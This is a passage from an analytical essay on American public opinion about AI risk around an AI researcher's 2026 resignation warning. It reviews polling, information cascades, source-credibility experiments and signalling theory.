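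A tighter comparison would use interviews from a few days before and after 8 September. Few other events fall within so short a period, and because Coxon gave the public no notice, people could not have changed their opinions in advance. A pollster already asking about AI that week could split the sample at the date of the post. This comparison would miss any effect that took weeks to develop, and it would need several thousand respondents to detect a three-point change.

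Coxon's resignation can't have caused opinions that people held months or years before he announced it. Pew found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited in August 2023, and again in each of the next three years. Quinnipiac's 55% dates from March 2026. The resignation can explain at most the increase in September, which was between zero and a few points on the questions that pollsters repeated.

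## What else explains public concern about AI?

Most of the worries Americans reported in 2026 differed from those that made insiders resign. People told pollsters they worried about AI's effects on jobs, privacy, schools and electricity bills, and about how criminals might use it. A large minority also thought human extinction was a serious possibility, but very few treated AI as a leading political issue.

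### What people say worries them

Job losses are the most consistent concern across polls. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. McClain and Park reported 71% when Pew asked about the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University, which set no time limit, found 70% in March 2026, up from 56% eleven months earlier. The three pollsters worded the question differently but still agree on both the level and the direction, unlike pollsters who asked about extinction.

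Privacy worries people at least as much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers 13 areas of life. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected AI to do harm and 6% expected it to do good. Children's safety online came next, followed by jobs and the accuracy of news. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists. In an April Fox News poll of registered voters, 63% said that AI hurts privacy.

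In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Annenberg's respondents were far less pessimistic on this, and the negative view led by only 11 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good.

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, have become unpopular very quickly. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten adults opposed one nearby, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. Quinnipiac gave opponents in its own poll three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reported that 53%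 were extremely or very concerned in July 2026, up from 41% in 2025.

The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac University's September poll. Misuse was already the greater concern before Coxon resigned. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans from November and December 2025, published by Anthropic (2026), people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic has an interest in public opinion about AI, but YouGov did the fieldwork, and Anthropic had no clear reason to want this result, since its own staff warn about losing control of AI.

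The October results offer the most useful comparison because the same people rated several risks on the same scale. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Human extinction came last at 33%, which is still a large share of adults.

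All these polls offered people a list, so they can't show what would have come to mind without one. People can also be wrong about why they feel uneasy. Someone who tells a pollster she worries about jobs may have started worrying after a frightening interview about superintelligence.

### Experience, news and guesswork

Few people base their worries about jobs on what has happened to them. While 70% of Americans expected fewer jobs, only 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. In the Fox News poll, 43% said AI made no difference to their personal lives. People who haven't lost their jobs can reasonably expect the job market to shrink, but that expectation has to come from news, employers' announcements or guesses about where the technology will lead.

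One survey result suggests that the words "artificial intelligence" themselves cause some worry. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason in that time. The first figure should be smaller, since every job lost to AI is also a job lost for any reason.

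Fear of becoming dependent on AI is also mostly about the future. In Anthropic's survey, 56% worried that people would become unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of those who worried said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

Misinformation is different because many people have encountered it themselves. In March, 28% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had shared a video and later learned that it was made with AI, a figure that excludes anyone who never found out. Some teachers also have direct evidence. In Anthropic's interviews with users of its chatbot, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline.

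Householders can see an increase in electricity prices on their own bills, but nobody can tell from a bill how much of it is due to a data centre. They have to rely on news reports, politicians or neighbours for that, so they could notice a real increase but mistake its cause.

Annenberg found no clear sign that people who had heard more about AI were more pessimistic about it, as might be expected if news coverage were causing the pessimism. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. When Annenberg considered use together with how much people had heard, only use predicted a less negative view. Use may not be the cause, since people who dislike AI presumably avoid it. Quinnipiac, by contrast, found more concern among people who said they knew more about AI. Of those who said they knew a great deal,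 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Nobody has experienced human extinction, so everyone who fears it relies on arguments, smaller incidents that seem to point towards it, or somebody's word. Insiders can therefore influence this fear much more than they can influence worries about jobs or bills.

### Distrust of AI companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents said so (45% had no trust at all and 29% had "not so much"), while only 3% had a lot. In Anthropic's own survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 43% for independent experts. Reassurance doesn't seem to help much, since two-thirds of Blue Rose Research's respondents distrusted leaders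 in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

Distrust of such a company could make an employee who breaks with it more credible. People discount a chief executive's reassurances because he profits when they believe him. A dissenting employee has seen the same work from the inside, but because he contradicts the company, that reason for doubt applies less to him, or not at all. He also tells distrustful people what they already suspected, and people tend to welcome that from anyone.

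But people can also distrust the dissenter. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon in public while still working there, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took his post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. These polls asked about companies and their leaders, not about employees who leave in protest, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

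Distrust is also a poor explanation for why Coxon in particular got so much attention. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Hinton, Leike and Kokotajlo resigned when trust was lower, and far fewer people saw what they wrote.

### Belief and salience

A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still give it little thought. The salience of AI, meaning how high it ranks among people's priorities, was very low in early and mid-2026. Jain's poll for The Argument, which interviewed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, measured both belief and salience. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

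Subtracting that quarter from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly one in thirteen of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity. The other 4% who named AI did not think extinction likely, which suggests that most voters who cared about AI politically were concerned about something other than extinction. These shares are approximate because the figures are rounded.

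Jain's headline was that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". That is a bit harsh. Voters may rank an issue low because they see nothing a politician could do about it, or because they have more urgent worries, such as paying rent. Many may also have said "likely" without much thought. Their belief is probably not very firm if it took no effort to state and doesn't affect how they vote.

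AI also started from a low position in other polls, though it was climbing. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but no other issue had gained as much importance over the year. AI ranked much higher in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Asking about the next five years favours a new technology over immediate concerns such as grocery prices, so the two results don't really conflict.

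Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI would likewise become a priority for voters only after a crisis.

The polls repeated around Coxon's resignation measured what people believed, and those beliefs hardly changed. His post could still have made people who were already worried think about AI more often without changing their answers. The Argument would have to repeat its question about top issues to find out whether it did.

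### Why Coxon's post travelled so far

Coxon's thread had more than twenty times the views of Leike's or Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, because a backlash against data centres had already made the audience receptive. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. By the summer of 2026, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both courted the industry, were moving to pause or restrict construction. In the first three months of that year, opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion.

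Annenberg's figures make it doubtful that the backlash against data centres explains much of the concern about AI, although the dates fit. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% while expectations about AI's effect on the country stayed flat. Constant users of AI opposed data centres about as much as people who never used it, so this opposition seems largely separate from opinions about the technology. About half the country already opposed local data centres when Sharma resigned in February, to a far smaller audience.

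paddo argues instead that the thread spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate of the chance of extinction. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also of Anthropic, backed the account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". In paddo's telling, earlier resignations had met with silence from colleagues. Axios also credits Hubinger with making the warning vastly more explosive.

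That difference from the earlier cases is real and probably important. Journalists had a much better story once a senior employee had put a number on the danger. But the attention could also have prompted colleagues to comment, since they are more likely to respond to a widely read post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commented too late to have caused the surge. He said on 13 September, five days after the post, that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

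Politicians from both parties reacted unusually fast. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The morning after the post, Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) carried a reaction from Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who pointed out that most "tech geeks" don't resign because what they are building could end humanity.

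This reaction was less bipartisan than it looked. Sanders had been drafting his bill before Coxon resigned. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and later met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Marcus (2026) complained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that people apparently on the right were attacking Coxon's character, partly by calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. The thread had passed 100 million views by the day after it appeared, before most politicians had said anything, so they can't have started the attention, though they could have prolonged it.

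Goertzel attributes the thread's spread to an organised campaign, and there was some coordination. paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. But journalists often agree to hold a story until a set time, and campaigners share each other's posts every day. Hardly any of those posts reach a hundred million views, so early help may have been necessary but was far from enough on its own.

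The messages also differed more than these accounts suggest. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike complained about priorities inside OpenAI, whereas Coxon told readers that their own lives were at stake. Readers with no interest in how OpenAI allocates its computers could still react to Coxon's warning.

Finally, Coxon may have been lucky. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided many of the participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely failed completely, but early downloads attracted later ones, so small chance differences at the start grew into large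 ones. If September 2026 could be repeated, Coxon's thread might well get 169 million views one time and five million another.

### How cascades work

Accidents like these can shape beliefs as well as downloads. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how in 1992, in their account of the information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is true. Each has a little private evidence, which is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier people decided but not the evidence they had.

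| Person | Own evidence suggests | Earlier verdicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | None | True |
| 2 | True | One "true" | True |
| 3 | False | Two "true" | True |
| 4 | False | Three "true" | True |
| 5 | False | Four "true" | True |

The first person has only her own evidence to go on, and it supports the warning, so she says the warning is true. The second person's evidence also supports it, so he agrees. The third person has evidence against the warning, but she can infer that the first two probably had evidence for it. Two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she sensibly ignores her own and also says "true". She would have said this whatever her evidence was, so the people after her learn nothing new from her answer. The fourth and fifth people are therefore in the same position as she was, and all five end up believing the warning, though the last three had evidence against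 it.

The model also gives the chance that a crowd is wrong. If p is the chance that one person's evidence is right, and a person with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, the first two people both reach the right verdict with probability p(1 + p)/2. They both reach the wrong one with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two people start over. With p at 0.6, those probabilities are 0.48 and 0.28, so the crowd settles on the truth 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or 63%, of the time. A million people copying one another are therefore barely more reliable than one person, who is right 60% of the time. If about a hundred of them pooled their evidence instead, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

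A true warning therefore has somewhat better odds than a false one as long as people's own evidence is worth something. The odds become equal as p falls to 0.5, where that evidence is worthless. Most people who saw Coxon's thread had almost no evidence of their own about whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine, so their p was close to 0.5.

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, which they called an availability cascade. It relies on people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid story gets publicity, so people recall it easily and think the danger more probable. They talk about it, which leads journalists and politicians to discuss it, and the extra coverage makes the story even easier to recall. Other people take this talk as a sign that the concern is justified. Some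 doubters keep quiet to avoid seeming callous, so agreement looks wider than it is.

Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly about needless scares, such as the alarm in 1989 over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But a story's vividness, the number of times people hear it and the approval they get for repeating it don't depend on whether it is true. As Lichtenberg notes, such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. So neither the 169 million views of Coxon's post nor evidence that it spread through a cascade can show whether he was right.

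The colleagues who backed him had evidence of their own and were not simply copying a crowd. paddo borrows the term "preference cascade" from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, meaning that people began to voice an opinion they had held privately once others had voiced it. The term fits only loosely, because more than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter on slowing AI development, and Amodei and Hinton had been giving the public their own estimates of catastrophe for some time. The 164,000 people who reposted the thread were mostly passing on a claim they could not check. An availability cascade should also have made many more people think the danger serious, but the repeated polls recorded a small rise at most, so what spread so fast was mostly attention.

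## Do people believe a warning more when it costs the speaker something?

Experiments since the 1960s suggest that people trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests or live by their own advice. Trust can increase much more than support for what the speaker proposes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about AI persuades more people when the speaker has given up shares to make it. The best evidence comes from studies of criminals, mayoral candidates, solar panels and climate scientists.

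### Arguing against one's own interest

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is, and a speaker can have one quality without the other. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to judge what used cars were worth from the standard list price and from estimates by people who had examined the cars. Some examiners knew more about cars than others, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. A skilled mechanic who is the seller's friend knows the car's value but has a reason to exaggerate it. An AI company's employee is in a similar position. Resigning can persuade the public that he is no longer biased in the company's favor, but it doesn't make him more expert.

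In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an early test of whether people trust a speaker who argues against his own interest. Participants read an invented newspaper interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

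However, the criminal had not given anything up, and would lose only if someone took his advice. His opinion was also surprising, and that alone may have made readers take it seriously. An employee who says that his own company is endangering the world is surprising too, whether or not he resigns. The experiment therefore applies about as well to Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon without leaving Anthropic, as to Coxon.

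Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied what makes people distrust a speaker in a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river in a small town. It could overhaul its waste disposal, which would put its finances at risk, or make gradual changes and perhaps ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned that he had past ties to industry or to environmental groups. Some learned that he was speaking to company workers, or to a crowd of environmentalists and people who made their living from tourism.

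The lawyer's background and his audience raised different doubts. If he had ties to environmental groups, he might have a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was addressing environmentalists, he might be telling them what they wanted to hear, a reporting bias. Participants thought he was sincere but misguided when the speech matched his background, and insincere when it matched what his audience wanted to hear. In both cases, he was less persuasive than when he said something unexpected for someone with his background or in front of that audience.

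This distinction helps to explain how people can respect an insider's sacrifice and still reject the warning. Giving up shares may convince them that he means what he says, but it doesn't address the worry that he has spent years among colleagues who exaggerate the danger. Ball accepted that Coxon was sincere but dismissed his warning. Goertzel described Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom. In Eagly's terms, that is a complaint about knowledge bias, which Coxon could not answer by giving up equity.

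Participants in the river experiment had no strong opinion about the issue beforehand, but many people who heard about Coxon already had a view of AI. For her thesis, Wood instead recruited 288 women students who already favoured or opposed restrictions on pornography on campus. She gave each an interview in which a student called Jim H. argued against her position. Some had first read Jim's opinions on free speech, which made his position on pornography either predictable or surprising. A control group learned nothing about his background.

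Readers thought the surprising Jim was less biased and attributed his position more to factual evidence. But the effect on their own opinions fell just short of statistical significance, and neither the surprising nor the predictable Jim was clearly more or less persuasive than the Jim with no known background. Wood reports a larger effect for the predictable Jim in her results section, but for the surprising Jim in her discussion. The discussion fits her other measurements better, so the results section probably contains an error. Either way, people who disagreed with a speaker could find him less biased without changing their minds much.

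Wood also reviewed about a dozen earlier experiments of this type. Speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and more expert, and persuaded more people, but some researchers had not found the predicted effect.

### Acts that back up words

Insiders who resign do more than argue against their interests, because they give up their jobs whether or not anyone listens. In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation of why people might respond to such sacrifices. People learn most of what they know from others, but it is easy to say things one doesn't believe, so anyone who believed everything they heard would be easy to mislead. Henrich argued that people therefore look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that someone who did not hold the stated belief would have reason to avoid. In his standard example, anyone can say that a mushroom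 is safe, but a person who thinks it is poisonous won't eat it, so watching someone eat it is much more convincing than hearing them recommend it.

In Henrich's account, such an act matters because a liar would lose by it. It need not be a sacrifice for the person who performs it. Someone who is right that the mushroom is safe gets a meal from eating it. Researchers had mainly used the idea to explain religious commitment until 2018, when *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, applied it to solar panels.

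The team studied a campaign in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. In each town, a volunteer "ambassador" encouraged neighbours to install panels through a group discount scheme. About a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the scheme themselves. In the paper's near-final draft, the researchers estimated that these ambassadors' towns had 19 more installations than the others, with a 95% range from 4 to 34.

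Keen ambassadors might both buy panels and recruit harder, which could explain the extra installations even if the ambassadors' own panels had no effect. To remove differences in enthusiasm, the researchers compared ambassadors by how suitable their roofs were for panels, since even a keen ambassador could not install them on a house that was too shaded or faced the wrong way. The estimate rose to 27 extra installations, though with only 56 towns the range was still wide, from 10 to 45.

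Kraft-Todd and colleagues then ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador who either had installed panels or had chosen not to, then rated how likely they were to install panels themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.1 when the ambassador had installed panels and 4.0 when he had not.

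In the second experiment, 399 people read the same appeal, but also learned that someone had overheard the ambassador saying in confidence what he really thought of solar power. People averaged 5.2 if he privately believed in solar panels and 2.4 if he did not. Whether he had installed panels himself changed the average by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 in the first experiment. He was more persuasive when he had no panels but privately believed in them (4.9) than when he had panels but privately thought them useless (2.5).

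People cared about the act mostly as a clue to what the ambassador believed. If the same is true of AI warnings, a sacrifice should persuade people who suspect that an insider is exaggerating for effect, but do very little for those who already think he is sincere. Most of Coxon's critics in the press were attacking his reasoning or his associates, so learning about his lost shares would not have answered their objections. Those who called the resignation a psy op did doubt his sincerity, so they are the people a sacrifice should have persuaded.

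The third experiment, with 1,206 people, covered four less popular habits, including buying only second-hand goods and replacing lawns with more sustainable plants. The effect was again positive, but less than half as large as in the first experiment. All three experiments measured only what people said they would do.

Another reason to be cautious about applying this to resignations is that the ambassadors did exactly what they were asking their neighbours to do. Coxon wanted governments to intervene rather than readers to quit their jobs, so his case is closer to that of a scientist who cuts her own emissions and then asks the public to support a carbon tax.

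### Climate scientists with large houses

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested almost that situation in a 2016 study of about 3,000 Americans, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016). Each participant read one of 18 short stories about a climate researcher who advises the public to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. The stories gave different details about the researcher's own habits.

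In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), the team repeated part of this with 3,646 people and added a question about public policy. In the scenario, an audience member asks the researcher how much energy he uses at home. He replies either that he has a modest house, efficient appliances and a green electricity supplier, or that he has a large house with high bills and has done nothing about them. Participants then answered six questions about his credibility, and the team combined their answers into a score from −1 to +1.

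| Outcome | Modest energy use | High energy use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility in 2016 (−1 to +1) | +0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Credibility in the repeat (−1 to +1) | +0.51 | +0.07 | 0.44 |
| Support for his policy (1 to 5) | Higher | Lower | About 0.2 for five policies, 0.07 for renewable energy |

The researcher's habits changed his credibility by 22% of the scale's length, but changed support for his policies by only about 5%. Most supporters of a carbon tax still supported it, though people thought much less of the scientist with the large house. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference in support was small enough to be due to chance.

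Even the difference in credibility comes partly from how it was measured. One of the six questions asks whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and participants had just read the answer. If everyone had gone from strongly agreeing to strongly disagreeing on that question alone, the score would have fallen by 0.33, three-quarters of the drop that Attari and colleagues found. Real answers were surely less extreme, but the credibility figures still overstate how much people's trust in the researcher's knowledge and honesty changed. The policy result doesn't depend on this question.

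A bigger problem for the question of sacrifice is that the repeat study had no neutral version in which nobody asks about the researcher's house. The difference could mean that people reward scientists who live modestly, punish hypocrites, or both. The first solar panel experiment has the same gap, because it compared an ambassador who had panels with one who had decided against them. Wood did include a neutral version, but her surprising speaker did not clearly change opinions more than a speaker with no background. The evidence that hypocrisy reduces trust in a speaker is therefore stronger than the evidence that sacrifice increases it.

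If people are responding to hypocrisy, company chiefs stand to lose more credibility than employees stand to gain. A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone while his company builds more powerful models closely resembles the scientist with the large house. An insider who resigns avoids that comparison even if he loses nothing by leaving. Coxon doesn't avoid it entirely, because he still holds shares in OpenAI.

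He also spent years making models more capable before he warned against doing so, but the team's results suggest that most people would overlook this. In a separate study, 1,772 people judged a researcher who had once flown all over the world or wasted energy at home. In versions where he had since changed his ways, his credibility recovered to about the level of a researcher with a small carbon footprint. Partial reform, such as cutting back to flying to two talks a year, worked nearly as well as complete reform.

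That last result also suggests that how much someone sacrifices may matter less than whether he sacrifices anything. People may notice whether his conduct fits his words without working out how much he gave up. If so, the difference between Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth, and Coxon, who forfeited shares that had not vested, would matter little to most people who heard about them.

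### Attention and memory

Facts about a speaker matter more to some listeners than to others. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments from either a likable or an unlikable speaker. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else paid more attention to whether they liked the speaker.

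Likability and sacrifice are different cues, but readers can use either to judge a message without studying it. Wood found a sign of this among her students, few of whom thought pornography on campus was an important issue. They remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was surprising than when they knew nothing about him, perhaps because they had already decided to trust him. This evidence suggests that an insider's sacrifice would sway people who glance at the story more than those who read it closely because they think their own future depends on it.

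The effect may also wear off. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), Yale students read articles attributed to sources they either trusted or distrusted. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible, for example, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed more minds at first. About a month later, the students had largely stopped connecting the content with its source, and the advantage had disappeared, partly because they had come to accept claims they first dismissed for coming from a distrusted source.

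If people process AI warnings in the same way, many will remember in a year that someone said AI might kill them, but forget that he gave up his shares to say it and that others attacked his motives. Later researchers have found that distrust of a source fades this way only under some conditions, so this may not happen.

### Experiments and surveys on AI warnings

In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the largest experiments on warnings of extinction from AI. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. People who read the existential headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about these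 immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not who delivered it, so they did not test whether people believe a warning more when the speaker has sacrificed something. They did show that headlines can raise concern about extinction without a story about someone giving up a fortune. It is much less clear how long the increase lasts outside an experiment, where people also see headlines that contradict one another.

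Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that studies global problems, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, just before Hinton left Google. It estimated that 9% of the public thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. These people can't have got the idea from the resignations that followed. But 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

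The same survey gives a rough idea of how much difference endorsements make. Technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research. YouGov had asked about a pause in three ways, only one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 leaders had signed, and support was between 58% and 61% each time. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders, added that others disagreed, and found 51% support. This lower figure may be due to differences between the samples or in the rest of the wording rather than to the weaker endorsement, because one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing argument and still found 60% support.

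In June 2023, the organisation asked Americans about the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that AI scientists and company heads had just signed. Of those asked, 59% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. This doesn't show that the signatories persuaded anyone, especially as many people had similar opinions in April.

The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% thought other problems were more important, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. These objections concern the claim rather than the people who made it, and signatories who had sacrificed more would not have answered them. But some respondents may have distrusted the signatories without saying so.

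### Whom people trust about AI

Polls about trust can show how much people trust insiders to begin with, though they are a poor substitute for experiments. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents put most trust in AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists.

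Insiders who leave can join one of these groups, as Kokotajlo did with his non-profit forecasting group. Their new positions might add as much to their credibility as what they gave up, so an experiment would have to measure the two effects separately.

One respondent in five trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. Since these people say they trust no one, their concern probably doesn't come from an insider's sacrifice winning their trust. They might still have picked up the idea from somebody they don't fully trust, as Hovland and Weiss's students did. The respondents who knew most about what AI can currently do were not more trusting either, and 26% of them trusted nobody. Those who knew least trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at non-profits.

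### An experiment nobody has run

A researcher could easily test the effect of forfeited equity directly by writing one short warning about losing control of AI and attributing it to a scientist who has just left an AI company. A quarter of the participants would read nothing about her shares. The others would read that she kept them, gave up $50,000 worth, or gave up $2 million worth. Half of each group would also read that she had feared AI since she was a student, and the other half that she used to think such fears silly. Participants would then rate her sincerity, expertise and bias separately, estimate the danger themselves, and say how much they support regulation. The researcher would repeat the last two questions a month later.

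Such an experiment would need a lot of people. Statisticians measure an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance threshold, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. The first solar panel experiment had a d of 0.75, which requires 28 people per group. The effect on climate policy support in Attari and colleagues' study was about 0.23, which requires about 300 per group. If forfeited shares had a little under half that effect on people's estimates of AI risk, say a d of 0.1, each group would need 1,570 people and the whole experiment nearly 6,300.

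Comparing the results with those of the group that reads nothing about shares would show whether people reward sacrifice or only punish hypocrisy, which the climate study could not show. If people reward sacrifice, the scientist who gave up $2 million should persuade more of them than the scientist whose shares nobody mentions. If they only punish hypocrisy, those two should do equally well, and the scientist who kept her shares should do worse. If Eagly and her colleagues were right about the two kinds of doubt, losing $2 million should make the scientist seem more sincere whatever her past, but her years of worrying about AI should still make her seem biased.

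## Does a sacrifice make a warning more likely to be true?

A sacrifice can be strong evidence that an insider believes her warning, but it is usually weak evidence that the warning is true. The experiments on persuasion don't address this difference, because they measured what audiences believed and not what they had good reason to believe. Economists and philosophers have spent decades studying what a listener should believe, and much of their work applies to insiders.

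### Warnings that cost nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, but such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer hiring a worker for either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If the worker would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can take her word for it. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, she will always say her ability is high, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

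Most speakers share some of their listeners' interests but not all. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows more than his listener and wants her to believe something a little different from the truth. In the model, he can credibly tell her only a range in which the truth lies, and the range gets wider as their interests diverge.

Suppose an insider privately rates the danger from AI between 0 and 100, and the public at first thinks every rating equally likely. The public also knows he wants people to believe a number 10 points above his own, because he thinks they are complacent. People can't correct for this by subtracting 10, since he would then add 20. The most he can credibly tell them is whether his rating is above or below 30. They will take "below" to mean about 15 and "above" to mean about 65. An insider whose rating is exactly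 30 wants them to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he has no reason to prefer either answer. Insiders with any other rating do best by answering honestly. If the insider wanted to raise the public's estimate by 25 points or more, nothing he said would be informative.

An insider's exact figure for the chance of catastrophe may therefore deserve no more weight than the word "high". This applies even if the insider isn't greedy, because a well-meant wish to spur people to act has the same effect as greed.

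### When a costly act is convincing

A costly signal is an act that shows a belief or trait because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked it. The standard account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see in advance which applicants will be productive, and every applicant has a reason to say they will be. Spence showed that education could distinguish the productive applicants even if it taught them nothing useful.

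In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Getting an amount of education y takes effort and money worth y for the less productive applicants, but only y/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises anyone's pay by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, reaching it takes more than the raise is worth for the less productive applicants and less for the more productive ones, so only the more productive ones do it.

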